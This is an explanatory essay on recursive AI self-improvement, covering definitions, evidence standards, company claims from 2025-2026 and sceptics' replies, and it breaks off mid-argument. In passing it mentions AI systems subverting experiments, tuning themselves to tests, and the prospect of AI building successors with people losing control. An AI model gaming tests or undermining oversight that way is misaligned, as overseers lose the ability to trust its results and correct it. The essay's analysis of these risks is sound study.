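# Early signs of AI self-improvement: what companies claim, what counts as evidence and how sceptics reply

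## What self-improvement can mean and what each meaning would have to show

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems improve AI systems, with each improvement making the next one easier or faster to reach. For decades it was a thought experiment. Since mid-2025, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, four of the companies that build the most capable models, have said, some more strongly than others, that their systems are beginning to help improve AI. These claims are hard to assess without first establishing what they mean, because people use "recursive self-improvement" to describe both a programmer with a good coding assistant and a machine that designs its own successor unaided.

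The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later coined the term "seed AI", which the entry *Seed AI* on the forum LessWrong defines as a general AI that starts with very little intelligence and repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. A seed AI is therefore a single program that edits itself, whereas Good's argument requires only that machines help to design machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this can happen in a mixed arrangement of people, AI agents,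 automated tests and data centres. The companies today describe this kind of mixed arrangement.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, is a very large network of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its builders first collect text, code and images, including a growing amount of text generated by other models. During pretraining, the network predicts each next fragment of text in the data, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly after every error. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips and produces a model that contains a lot of knowledge but follows instructions badly.

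Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a program, a person or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, where a program can mark the result right or wrong, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass tests. Staff then evaluate the model on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test tasks, and look for unwanted behaviour. Finally they add a scaffold, which is code that gives the model tools, memory and a working procedure without changing the model itself. In practice the stages overlap. The research group Epoch AI considered sorting the work by stage for *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), its catalogue of what AI researchers do, but decided against it, partly because tasks like writing experiment code occur in nearly every stage.

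Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the labour differently, into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks the research cycle into four steps: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Typically, someone suspects that a different mix of data would help, and trains one small model with the new mix and another without it. If the new mix does better, and still does at larger scale, it goes into the next big training run.

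All this takes people, experiment compute (the computing power for many trial runs) and training compute (the computing power for the big run that produces the model). *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) stresses that people and experiment compute are needed together, because researchers can't test their ideas without chips, and chips are wasted without ideas to test. Together they produce algorithmic progress, which means better methods that reach the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual way to combine the two sources of improvement, which is to multiply training compute by the gain from better methods and call the product effective compute. A method that halves the compute needed for a given capability has the same effect as using twice as many chips.

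### Five claims

Someone who says that AI is improving AI could be making any of these claims.

1. Assistance: AI helps the people who build AI.
2. Component improvement: an AI system improves one part of its own system, such as its training code or its scaffold.
3. Acceleration: AI raises the overall pace at which models improve.
4. Feedback: the faster pace yields better AI, which raises the pace again.
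5. Autonomy: AI builds its successor without people.

Recursive self-improvement usually means a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version. Anthropic reserves the term for AI that does this work autonomously. This difference is one reason why two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

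Three familiar loops, two of them much older than today's AI, help to show where the lines fall.

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a chip can run. Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can compile itself. If they add a trick that makes every compiled program 10% faster, they first compile the new version with the old one. This gives them a compiler that produces faster programs but still runs at the old speed. They then use that compiler to compile the new version again, and the result also runs 10% faster. Further passes change nothing, so the program has improved itself once, using an idea that people supplied.

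Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, have a notation that makes the trouble visible. They write one round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\big(X^{(k)};\, \Phi^{(k)}\big)$$

where *X* is the thing under improvement, Φ is the feedback on how well it does, *k* counts the rounds, and the "improver" 𝓘 is whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. In the compiler's case *X* gets better while 𝓘, the team of developers, stays roughly as good as it was. Recursion requires 𝓘 to get better as well, and a system can gain a lot of ability at its tasks without gaining any at producing further improvements. Roman Yampolskiy drew a similar line in 2015, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up: weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement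 raises the ability to improve. By that paper's reckoning no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind.

A model that writes its own training data comes closer. In a method called STaR, a model writes out worked solutions to problems, a filter keeps the ones that reach the right answer, and the model trains on those and starts again. A better model solves more problems, which gives it more to train on, so each round helps the next. But the answer key comes from outside and never changes. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, call this bounded self-refinement, meaning improvement against a fixed external evaluator, which converges. Open-ended self-improvement would also change the criteria and the process of improvement. Without the answer key, the model may reinforce its own mistakes or degrade from training on its own output. STaR is a clear case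 of component improvement, but the loop alone doesn't show whether a laboratory's next model will arrive sooner.

The third loop is chip design. Engineers design chips with software that runs on the previous generation of chips, so better chips give them faster tools for designing the next ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists chip designs among the things AI could improve for its successors, and uses the "self" in self-improvement to mean only that the process loops back on itself. By that standard the chip industry has had such a loop for decades, but it has not led to an explosion. Chips improved at a roughly steady rate while companies put more engineers and money into each generation, because the problems got harder about as fast as the tools got better. The claim of feedback can therefore be false even when a loop exists, if the loop is too weak to keep raising the pace of improvement.

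Either of the last two claims on the list can also be true without the other. The pace could keep rising at a laboratory where people still choose every research direction. An AI could also build its successor alone but slowly, with each generation barely better than the one before.

### What would count as evidence

The claim that AI assists people is the easiest to believe, but it is still hard to measure. If it is true, people finish more work with AI than without it on the same kind of task. But output can also rise because a company hired more or better staff, or because people give AI only the jobs that suit it and count only those. A clean comparison would take equal teams and randomly choose which ones may use AI. Chan and colleagues would add a third arm in which AI works alone, to compare with people alone and the two together.

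Participants in trials of AI tools no longer want to be in the group without AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, found this in a study of software developers. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand, for fear of having to do them by hand. If the tasks that gain most from AI never enter the trial, the trial understates the gain, and the error grows as the tools improve.

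Component improvement is simpler to check. Researchers can time the old and new training code on the same chips, or run the old and new scaffolds on tasks that neither has met. The tasks have to be new because the main rival explanation for a gain is that the system tuned itself to the test. Another is brute search. A system that tries ten thousand variants may find a good one without any insight, so the comparison should also include a human engineer and a plain random search with the same compute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that even a real improvement to one component need not improve a system's general ability to do research. Amdahl's law also limits how much a faster step can speed up a whole project. If a step takes up 10% of the time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 1.1. The slow steps that remain then limit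 the project's speed. Anthropic reports that its AI already writes so much code that human review has become the new constraint.

Most of the current dispute is about acceleration. The quantity in question is the factor by which AI assistance raises the pace at which models improve, compared with the pace without it, and nobody can observe the pace without it. What one can observe is models getting better faster than before. That has several other possible causes:

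- The company spent more compute, on the big training run or on experiments.
- It hired more researchers.
- People found a better training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a faster trend on three of four measures, and it set in over the same few months as a new type of model that reasons at length before it answers, much heavier use of reinforcement learning, and more computing power spent on each answer.
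- Training has targeted the tests. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of a jump in scores by Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, raises this possibility about the company's internal benchmarks, along with the possibility that the model simply had more compute than the trend would predict.

To separate these causes, an analyst first has to combine many benchmarks into one score, called a capability index, so that models from different dates can be compared. The next step is to estimate how much of the gain in that score the growth in training compute would have produced anyway. The remainder is roughly algorithmic progress. The analyst then estimates how much of that remainder extra staff and extra compute for experiments can explain. Only the part they can't explain could be AI's own contribution.

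In autumn 2026 METR tried something of this kind inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks examining performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

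Tadepalli points to a problem that would remain even with better access. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Productivity and compute then rise together, and someone has to judge how much each contributed to the result.

Showing feedback takes still more evidence, because the pace has to keep rising after allowing for inputs. A single step up to a faster, steady pace would show only acceleration. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes this distinction in its *Speed-up calculator*, which estimates how much automating research would speed up progress even if the speed-up did not sustain itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* covers the self-sustaining case and examines whether software progress could keep accelerating with the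 stock of hardware held fixed.

Holding hardware fixed matters because better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes this loop, which could produce a rising curve even if AI contributed no research. In the notation above, the telling experiment would keep *X* and Φ the same and change only the improver. Successive generations of models would get the same research job, starting point and compute, to test whether each generation produces a larger improvement than the last. The experiment would need at least three generations, because two can show a rise but not whether it continues.

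Evidence of autonomy would be a successor that AI agents planned, trained and tested, and that is better than its predecessor. The rival explanation is that people supplied the decisive part out of sight, by choosing the goal, writing the scoring rule or rescuing a run that had gone wrong. Chen and colleagues sort systems by who or what validates each improvement: a person who reviews every change, an automatic signal with people auditing the outcome, or the system alone. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey belong to the middle group. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks anyone who claims autonomy to state how much human involvement remains and where, which seems a reasonable minimum. A stricter test would remove people for one whole generation and compare the result with the work of a team that kept people involved.

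*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares the gap to one in biology, where seventy years of trying to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals has produced many of the components but no organism.

### Two laboratories with the same 80%

The share of code that AI writes is the most quoted kind of figure, but it isn't enough to decide between these claims, because the same share can go with very different changes in output. Suppose AI writes 80% of the code at two laboratories, A and B. A's staff write as much by hand as before, and AI adds four lines for each of theirs, so A produces five times as much useful code as it used to. B's staff write a fifth as much by hand as before and spend the time they save on checking the results, so B produces the same amount of useful code as it used to.

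Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses a standard economics formula to estimate research output from code output. If coding took up a share β of a researcher's time before AI, and code output rises *M*-fold while the researcher's other work stays the same, then total output rises by a factor of *M*^β, which is the uplift. Kwa treats one half as a reasonable middle guess for β, which gives A's researchers an uplift of √5, or about 2.24.

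A's models improve less than 2.24 times as fast as before, because researchers are only one input. Kwa and Tadepalli both use a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The exponents are rough, but the form of the rule is plausible. Under this rule, A's models improve 2.24^0.55, or about 1.56, times as fast as before, while B's improve at the old pace.

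Now let B triple its experiment compute and change nothing else. Its pace rises by 3^0.45, or about 1.64.

| | A | B | B with triple compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Useful code, compared with before AI | 5× | 1× | 1× |
| Uplift per researcher | 2.24× | 1× | 1× |
| Experiment compute | 1× | 1× | 3× |
| Pace of improvement | 1.56× | 1× | 1.64× |
| Pace due to AI alone | 1.56× | 1× | 1× |

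An outsider who sees only the code share and the pace would now wrongly pick B as the laboratory that AI has accelerated. Counting lines of code instead of shares doesn't help much. Kwa reports that in a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. B's line count could easily double without B making any more progress.

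### Proposals for measuring the automation of AI research

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics that companies, governments and outside groups could track. The metrics for assistance are the trials with three kinds of team, regular staff surveys, and software that records how researchers divide their time between doing the work and directing or checking AI. The most direct metric for acceleration is compute efficiency, measured as the percentage fall over a year in the compute needed for a given benchmark score. Metrics relevant to autonomy include lists of what AI systems may do without human approval, such as launching a training run, and records of AI's part in high-stakes decisions. Other metrics cover resources, including headcount, the split of compute between uses, and compute costs as a percentage of all research spending. Several help show whether people can still oversee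 the work, for example how often AI subverts an experiment or how many defects reviewers miss.

None of the fourteen metrics measures feedback directly. Researchers would have to infer it from several years of efficiency figures, and Chan and colleagues concede that those figures don't separate the causes of a gain. The spending share has the same weakness, since it rises both when AI replaces staff and when chips get more expensive.

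Epoch AI's catalogue is more detailed. It divides the work of a frontier company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, some as specific as watching a training run for trouble, and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement). So far the ratings are Epoch's own judgement, and Epoch acknowledges that they are subjective. They are mainly useful for showing what a benchmark leaves out. A model may be excellent at fine-tuning a small network and hopeless at running five projects at once with no clear criterion of success, and a list that includes both tasks shows that gap.

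Companies have started to publish some of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both report their contributors' productivity, and that OpenAI also reports the speed of its experiments and how often people have to step in. According to the paper, neither company has named a level at which any of these numbers would trigger a limit. In *When AI Builds AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judges the existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and complains that nearly all of it comes from patchy, voluntary releases.

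Chan and colleagues warn that, even with full data, the link between automation and pace may be far from proportional. Suppose that AI did its share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, one step after another. Automating 80% of the work would then make the whole at most five times as fast, 90% ten times, and 95% twenty times. A laboratory could report high automation for years with little improvement in its models. If AI then took over one last human step, perhaps the choice of research direction, the pace would jump while the automation figure moved by a few points.

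## What the companies have claimed

The four companies made their statements between July 2025 and November 2026. They didn't all make the same claim out of the five, and the evidence they published with the statements ranges from none to pages of internal data.

### July 2025 to May 2026

The first of these claims came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 30 July 2025. In a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and he called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable". He also wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was now in sight. He named no system and gave no measurement or example, so nobody outside Meta could examine the improvement or tell what had improved, by how much, or what part Meta's engineers had in it. Taken literally, this is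 a claim of component improvement, since a system that improves itself must at least change some part of itself. It could also be an exaggerated description of programmers using a good coding assistant.

OpenAI was more specific on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes code and carries out long jobs on a computer. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes it as the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI said the team used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. People ran the project, so this counts as assistance. OpenAI also claimed a "powerful acceleration" of its research, engineering and product teams, which is a claim about uplift and not yet about the pace at which models improve.

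OpenAI supported these claims with anecdotes and gave no measured speed-up. The benchmark scores in its announcement measure the new model's abilities, not how much time its early versions saved the team. The model scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, against 64.0% for its predecessor, and the two were almost level on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Some headlines still said that Codex had built itself. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called that an overstatement on the day of the release, and pointed out that some other software firms were already using AI for similar jobs.

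Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a forecast instead. In *Automating AI Research*, an issue of his newsletter dated 4 May 2026, Clark (2026) put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his figure for 2027 as 30%. He meant a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". This is the fifth claim, autonomy, but Clark forecast only the ability, and a company could own such a system while keeping people in charge of the work. He didn't expect it in 2026, but he thought that within a year or two someone might show a model training its successor from start to finish. They would probably do it with a model well behind the frontier, because frontier models cost much more and take the work of many people.

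Clark relied mainly on public information, most of it benchmark results in coding and in the basic skills of AI research. He granted that every benchmark has flaws and asked readers to look at the trend across all of them. He concluded that AI could already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that nobody yet knew how much of AI research it could automate. His forecast depends on AI automating the research as well. He argued that if scaling trends continue, models may become creative enough to replace human researchers in finding new directions. He showed no calculation that leads from the benchmarks to 60%, so the number is best read as a considered guess by a well-placed person who says he reached it reluctantly.

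### June 2026

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" entered the companies' policy arguments the next month. On 2 June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of proposals for US federal law, said the company saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems" and defined RSI as "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI". This is the claim of acceleration, because a laboratory meets the definition as soon as AI speeds up its work, even if that gain leads to no further gains and people make every decision.

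OpenAI gave no data for the early signs. Later in the document, it wrote that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards RSI, and it proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, urgently develop one. People can notice a speed-up before anyone can measure it well, but readers have only OpenAI's word for this one. The first paragraph uses RSI to refer to a present speed-up, while most of the document treats it as a future danger, possibly the defining problem of AI governance in the coming decade. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), which published a commentary on the text, called RSI the document's "spine" because it frames the claims that follow.

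Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, from the same month, has far more data and uses "RSI" only for autonomous self-improvement. "We are not there yet," Anthropic wrote, adding that this stage isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The essay's timeline of AI's role at the company puts this stage last and dates it "20XX?".

Anthropic did claim that its work is already accelerating, because its staff delegate a growing share of AI development to its model Claude. It supported this with counts of merged code, a staff survey and a series of experiments. Most of this evidence concerns uplift or skill at set tasks, so it supports the claim of assistance more directly than the claim of acceleration. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude could work out how to reach a given goal but was still well behind people at choosing goals.

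The essay *When AI builds itself* made the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) famous. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase "erupted on social media" after the essay appeared, and the Japanese company Sakana AI launched a research group called the RSI Lab. Much of the excitement was about an essay that said RSI, as it defined the term, had not arrived.

Anthropic described three possible futures:

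- **The trend stalls.** The rising curves turn out to be S-curves, which climb steeply and then flatten. Perhaps good research judgement can't come from more compute and data, or chips and electricity run short. Today's AI still spreads through the economy and changes a great deal.
- **Efficiency gains compound.** AI does most of the work of AI development while people set the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.
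- **AI builds its successors.** The pace of progress then depends on compute and on how fast AI finds more efficient methods, and people move mostly to oversight and checking.

Anthropic thought the evidence pointed to compounding gains with people still in charge. It called full self-improvement plausible. It included the stall scenario for completeness but thought it unlikely, because every capability it could measure had followed the same curve and none of the curves had yet bent. This is a weaker reason than it sounds, since an S-curve looks just like an exponential until shortly before it bends. The scenario Anthropic considered most likely does not meet the company's own definition of recursive self-improvement, although it would meet the one OpenAI gave the same month.

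### September to November 2026

OpenAI published its first substantial data on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company said it had met its goal from the previous autumn of creating an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

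The figures show that OpenAI's researchers relied heavily on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown a lot over that time. Agents were succeeding more often at the tasks researchers gave them, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI didn't give a threshold for counting a system as an intern, so outsiders can check that the trends point upwards but not whether the goal was met.

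OpenAI's post claims firmly that agents assist research and more tentatively that they speed it up. The company wrote that the findings were consistent with a widespread impression among its staff that agents were speeding up research, but warned that overall progress would probably lag behind the figures. People still set the priorities, judged the ideas and results, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI also wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", meaning full RSI in which the systems act as people intend. Full RSI is plainly more than the speed-up that the company had called RSI in June.

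Anthropic answered eleven days later with its own figure. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, with people supervising. Claude was "collaborating" on about 90% of the work, meaning that it did large chunks under close human direction. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so the categories must overlap. The rise from zero to about a quarter in six months is striking, and it is more direct evidence of autonomy than a count of code. But it measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done, and Anthropic did not say how close it thought it was to a Claude that builds its successor alone.

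In May, Clark judged Google DeepMind the most cautious of the big three laboratories. That changed on 29 November, when newspapers published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, its head since August. The company had just released four versions of its Gemini 4 model in quick succession. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. His claim goes further than "early signs", because it credits recursive self-improvement with gains that customers can already use.

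How much further depends on what Kavukcuoglu meant, and the newspapers describe the approach differently. The News International says it has AI systems help scientists design, train, debug and enhance their successors. Morris (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, an Arabic version of the *Financial Times* interview, describes a technique that lets AI systems develop themselves. Both accounts are secondhand, but only the first fits comfortably with Kavukcuoglu's assurance, which Morris also reports, that Google would never give up human oversight entirely.

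Kavukcuoglu gave no figures. In the same interview he offered a second explanation, that the company had improved gradually as investments it chose six or seven months earlier succeeded one by one. Both explanations may be true, but without numbers nobody can tell how much each contributed to the gain. In October, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress.

### One phrase for different claims

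The difference between OpenAI's definition and Anthropic's is found across the industry, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that recursive self-improvement in the looser sense has been going on for years, since people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. The claim is true in that sense, but not very surprising. No company has claimed that its present systems improve themselves autonomously, which would be momentous.

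| Date | Company | Claim about the present | Published support | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Meta | Component improvement, if taken literally | None | Not stated |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Assistance, with faster teams | Anecdotes | Run the project |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Acceleration | None | Not stated |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Acceleration, but not autonomy | Code counts, survey, experiments | Choose goals, judge results |
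| September 2026 | OpenAI | Assistance and, tentatively, acceleration | Data on usage, experiments and task success | Set priorities, judge results |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, as reported by ABC News | Assistance, with Claude leading some work | Shares of research and development | Supervise |
| November 2026 | Google DeepMind, as reported by The News International | Acceleration | None | Keep oversight |

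Of these texts, only Meta's letter could suggest a loop without people, and only because Zuckerberg doesn't mention them. The other three companies have all said that people still direct or oversee the work. None of the seven statements shows feedback, which is the fourth claim. But the companies argue that feedback should follow, and their argument doesn't require AI to work alone.

### The argument from incremental work

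An obvious objection to the companies' evidence is that people still do the part that matters most, which is choosing what to work on. Anthropic raised this objection against itself in June and gave the best reply that any of the companies has published. Clark, who co-wrote the essay with Marina Favaro, had made much the same case in his newsletter a month earlier, so the two versions shouldn't count as independent support. In outline it goes like this:

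1. Ideas that transform AI come years apart. The usual examples are the Transformer, the network design that today's frontier models use, and mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network on each input.
2. In between, most progress is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.
3. AI is now very good at that kind of work.
4. The pace of large-scale research depends mostly on how fast researchers can run experiments, how many they can run at once and how soon the results come back.
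5. So if people keep only the small share of the work that consists of setting directions, and AI does the rest, each person can steer far more research than before, and progress compounds even if AI never acquires research taste.

Both versions quote Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. Clark calls the perspiration "schlep", meaning the tedious labour of improving and debugging systems. He adds that a lot of research consists of rerunning old experiments with different settings, and that AI can choose the settings too. He concludes, a little more modestly than Anthropic, that even uncreative systems can improve themselves, but more slowly than systems that have new ideas.

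The argument answers the objection well by showing that an AI without taste could still speed up research a great deal, because so much of research doesn't call for taste. The third premise is also supported by tests in which models improve code or run experiments towards a fixed goal. The first two premises have much less evidence. Anthropic and Clark support them with a couple of famous examples and their own knowledge of the field, and neither measures what share of past progress came from incremental work. The fourth premise both supports and weakens the argument, since running more experiments also takes more compute.

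"Compounds" is the word that needs the most care. Suppose that setting directions takes up 5% of the work and always takes people the same time, and that each new generation of AI halves the time needed for the other 95%. After *n* generations, research runs faster than at the start by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.05 + 0.95/2^{n}}$$

which comes to about 1.9 after one generation, 3.5 after two, 5.9 after three, 9.1 after four and 12.5 after five. Early on this looks like compounding, with each generation multiplying the pace by nearly two. But the fifth adds only 37%, and Amdahl's law, which Anthropic itself cites, keeps the total below 20. A twentyfold speed-up would still be enormous. It just isn't open-ended. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort.

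AI would have to take over some of the choosing as well to lift the ceiling. Anthropic thinks it might: on the company's more ambitious reading, research taste could be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. The company cites some early and narrow evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but admits that it is unclear whether today's training methods can fully develop research taste. At OpenAI, agents did more of every kind of research work in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output.

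## Why sceptics say assistance and gradual progress are not self-improvement

Few of the companies' critics deny that AI helps people build AI. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, a reply to the company's June essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that Anthropic's systems have become considerably better at writing code. Some critics deny that progress has sped up. Others deny that AI is the cause, that the process is recursive, or that it will go far. Evidence against one of these denials may not count against the others, so it matters which ones each critic makes.

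### What the sceptics deny

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself but sees no signs of acceleration. He wrote this in September, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Eryk Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. This estimate makes Naam's denial of acceleration harder to maintain, at least for Anthropic.

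Other critics doubt that AI deserves the credit. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* complains that the June essay doesn't separate the loop's contribution from that of more compute, more data and human-led research, which is more a request for evidence than a denial. Salvaggio suggests instead that the cause is companies now training their models heavily on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding. Marcus credits harnesses (another word for scaffolds) and symbolic tools, which are programs that follow explicit rules. METR, however, attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, though with substantial uncertainty.

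Marcus mainly objects that nothing recursive has happened. He calls the essay a "bait and switch" because Anthropic warned about people losing control of self-improving systems but had only shown faster coding, "entirely under human control". Richard Pickering (2026), in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, likewise argues that AI-assisted development differs fundamentally from self-improvement. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, probably agrees. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes his post that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "hype train", but the one-line post doesn't show which of their claims he rejects.

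The most developed sceptical case is about how far the process can go. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) says an intelligence explosion requires a closed loop, gains that grow with each round, and too little friction to cancel those gains. He expects all three conditions to fail in part, and thinks that in hindsight progress will look more linear than exponential. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the bottlenecks as "structural, not incidental", meaning that faster model development wouldn't remove them.

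AI sceptics don't always doubt that AI can improve itself. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement* comes from a self-described sceptic who thinks the process is "scarily plausible" and might already have started.

### Tools have always helped to build tools

Marcus describes today's self-improvement as a useful coding tool that people can leverage, and John Thickstun's remark that the looser kind has been going on for years is similar. Spelled out, the argument is:

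1. People have long used one generation of tools to make the next, as they do with compilers and chip-design software.
2. None of those tools set off a runaway process.
3. An AI that writes code for the next AI is another such tool.
4. So AI-written code is nothing new and no reason to expect a runaway process.

The first two premises are true, and they show that a feedback loop can exist for decades without exploding. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* likewise argues that even if AI reaches human ability, the mathematics doesn't make a runaway loop inevitable, and the feedback could easily fade.

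The third premise is the weak one. A compiler does one fixed step and leaves the rest to people, whereas a coding agent can write an experiment, run it, read the result and choose the next settings. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark, who in October 2025 described the stage then reached as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". The number of bits matters a lot because, by Amdahl's law, the work left to people limits how much any tool can speed up the whole. The history of tools that each did a small part of the work is therefore a poor guide to one that does most of it.

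The argument still works well against the figure that prompted it. If AI writes 80% of a company's new code, the company uses AI a great deal, but we can't infer from this whether AI is improving itself in a loop.

### The missing "self"

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Something improves itself only if the thing making the change is also the thing that changes. When Claude writes training code for the next Claude, the old model's parameters stay the same, and the improved model is a different one. Producing it also takes staff, chips, data and several other models. On this view, the company is improving its products, rather than a model improving itself.

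A related objection concerns scaffolds, the prompts and code around a model. In the comments on *It's not that hard to build recursively self-improving AI*, a reader argues that a system which rewrites its own prompt hasn't improved, because the prompt isn't part of the model. The reader compares this to an author practising a skill without becoming a different author. There is some evidence that the distinction matters. Chen and colleagues describe controlled studies in which success at discovering new algorithms depended heavily on the code around the model, such as how it divided a budget between many shallow attempts and a few deep ones. Better search code could even make up for a smaller model. Chen and colleagues warn against crediting such gains to the model's own recursive ability.

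The sceptics are right about the word "self-improvement", but we can learn little from this about the pace of progress. A teacher who trains a better teacher hasn't improved herself, but the school can still get better with every generation. If we count the company, its staff and its models as a single system, that system does work on itself. The open question is whether it gets better at making improvements.

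Where one draws the boundary matters more for control. If a company's staff keep some of the decisions in a loop for themselves, the loop can't run faster than they make those decisions, and they can stop it. The sound part of Marcus's complaint is that evidence about a loop with people in it doesn't show that people are about to lose control.

### People still choose the goals and judge the results

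The argument from human direction is the one that the companies themselves come closest to accepting:

1. A process is self-improvement only if the system chooses what to improve and judges whether the change worked.
2. People at the companies still do most of both.
3. So the companies are describing people who improve AI with the help of AI.

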